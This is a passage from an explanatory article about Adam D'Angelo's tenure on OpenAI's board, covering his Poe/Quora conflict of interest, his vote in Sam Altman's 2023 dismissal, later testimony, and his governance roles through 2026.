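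Quora launched Poe in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* dates D'Angelo's announcement of Poe to February 2023. By either date, he had been running both Poe and Quora for at least nine months when the board dismissed Altman.

Loeber argued the day after the dismissal that D'Angelo should have resigned from the board when he began working on Poe, which partly relied on OpenAI's technology and partly competed with OpenAI. Hoffman had left the board in early 2023 over possible conflicts with his investments, and Loeber considered D'Angelo's conflict more direct. Loeber added that he was not accusing any director of acting on a conflict.

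The comparison with Hoffman is weaker than it looks. One of Loeber's readers, citing a report by the news site Semafor, said that Altman had forced Hoffman out. If so, Hoffman's exit is better evidence of what Altman would tolerate than of what directors thought proper. Karnofsky's resignation is a better precedent. He left in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

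Altman (2023) answered the criticism on X on 30 November, just after his return. He wrote that D'Angelo had "always been very clear" with him and the board about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate, and had offered to leave if the board thought it necessary. He added that Quora was a large customer of OpenAI and that the board had found it helpful to have a customer as a member. OpenAI's official announcement of Altman's return does not mention Poe or Quora, so this defence was Altman's own.

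Altman had a reason to be polite, since D'Angelo was still on the board that oversaw him. But D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman two weeks earlier, and Altman could have used the conflict against him. Altman defended him instead, which makes the account more believable.

It still answers only half of Loeber's objection. A director whose company is both a customer and a competitor can tell the other directors how well OpenAI's product works, but can also learn what OpenAI plans to do next. Altman did not say which decisions D'Angelo had recused himself from, or when D'Angelo had offered to leave. Since the 2019 voting rule did not apply to Poe, any recusal was up to D'Angelo and his fellow directors.

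D'Angelo had a possible commercial grievance against OpenAI, but the evidence that has since come out about the dismissal points to other reasons for his vote. On 6 November 2023, eleven days before the dismissal, OpenAI had announced that users would be able to build and share their own chatbots within ChatGPT, much as they already could on Poe.

### The vote to dismiss Altman

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left by mid-July, and the board did not replace them. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. On 16 November the last four signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They announced the decision the next day, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and removed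 Brockman as a director too.

More than 750 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Fortune (2023) reported that on 22 November OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one of the six previous directors to keep his seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up theirs, and Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs.

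D'Angelo's vote to remove Altman is weak evidence of how fast D'Angelo wanted OpenAI to move. Toner (2023) wrote when she resigned that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She gave a similar explanation under oath in 2026, citing concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). The directors may also have been thinking about AGI. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". But this was her summary of their views, and it concerns who should be in charge of AGI rather than how quickly to build it.

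### What the lawsuit revealed

No testimony by D'Angelo has come to light, so his part in the dismissal has to be reconstructed from what others said and wrote. The most specific account is Sutskever's, from an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a lawyer asks which of them had requested it. Sutskever answers, "It was most likely Adam D'Angelo," and recalls D'Angelo asking whether he had screenshots. Moments later he is less sure, and says the request came from "either Adam or the three of them together".

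If Sutskever's first answer is right, D'Angelo wanted written evidence before he acted, which is to his credit. But the evidence was one-sided, because most or all of the screenshots came from Murati and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to some of them, but did not know whether anyone had. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". D'Angelo had been a director for five and a half years by then, so this criticism applies less to him than to Toner, who had joined in 2021.

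Sutskever also testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left in 2023, which gave him that majority. Sutskever evidently did not count D'Angelo as a firm ally of Altman's. His testimony supports Loeber's 2023 guess that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed.

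The weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever opposed it. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that none was against it, but he named only Toner as especially keen. His account is weak evidence of D'Angelo's own view. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

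Messages shown at the trial in 2026 suggest that D'Angelo acted as a negotiator. In the texts Field describes, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", but Altman said he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo it would not work. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that two days later, on 21 November, Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the board that was eventually appointed, to Microsoft's executives. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers too risky, but GeekWire reports no objection to D'Angelo.

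Altman told the executives that he would "accept" the arrangement, which suggests it was a compromise. CNBC had already reported in 2023 that D'Angelo played a major role in the talks. D'Angelo probably kept his seat because the departing directors wanted one of their own to stay and Altman was willing to accept him, but the messages don't include the reason.

### His roles since 2024

When he returned, Altman told staff that all three members of the new board would oversee an independent review of what had happened. In an update of 8 December 2023, OpenAI gave that task to a committee of only Taylor and Summers, so D'Angelo did not oversee a review of his own decision.

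In March 2024 OpenAI added three directors and returned Altman to the board, where he again served with D'Angelo. That May, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that the committee's members included D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Several researchers had left OpenAI that month with concerns about such decisions.

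The committee has since gained more power and a new chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon. It reviews OpenAI's models and can require fixes or delays before a release, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which lists D'Angelo as a member. The article was written with AI assistance, so a list from OpenAI would be stronger evidence of his membership. If the article is correct, D'Angelo now has the kind of formal say over releases that Altman proposed for the board in 2015. How he has used it is not public.

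OpenAI restructured in October 2025. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake in the business worth about $130 billion. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission and the interests of others besides its shareholders. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* names D'Angelo as an independent director of the Foundation and says that every Foundation director except Kolter also serves on the company's board. D'Angelo, who had joined the board of a small charity, thus held seats on two boards, one of them at a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

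OpenAI still listed him as a director in June 2026. In July the OpenAI Foundation announced that two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, were joining both boards. Christiano followed in September, with a vote only at the Foundation. Neither announcement mentions anyone leaving, so D'Angelo very probably still holds both seats in December 2026. OpenAI had promised that a second director would give up a vote on the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano's appointment seems to satisfy that promise, so D'Angelo and the others would not have to give up their votes.

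D'Angelo's conflict of interest over Poe has changed but remains. Sometime before he stepped down as Quora's chief executive, he laid off staff and ended the subsidy Poe had received from the profitable question-and-answer site, according to Laffaz's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams as CEO Pushes AI Platform Poe*. A smaller Poe is less of a threat to OpenAI. But a Poe that has to cover its own costs may depend more on the prices charged by OpenAI, which D'Angelo helps govern.

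In November 2026 D'Angelo handed the job of chief executive to John Peacock and became Quora's executive chair. He no longer runs Poe from day to day, but an executive chair still helps set the company's strategy, and he presumably still owns a large share of Quora. OpenAI could go public in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). It would then have to disclose large transactions in which its directors have a material interest, and these could include Quora's payments to OpenAI.
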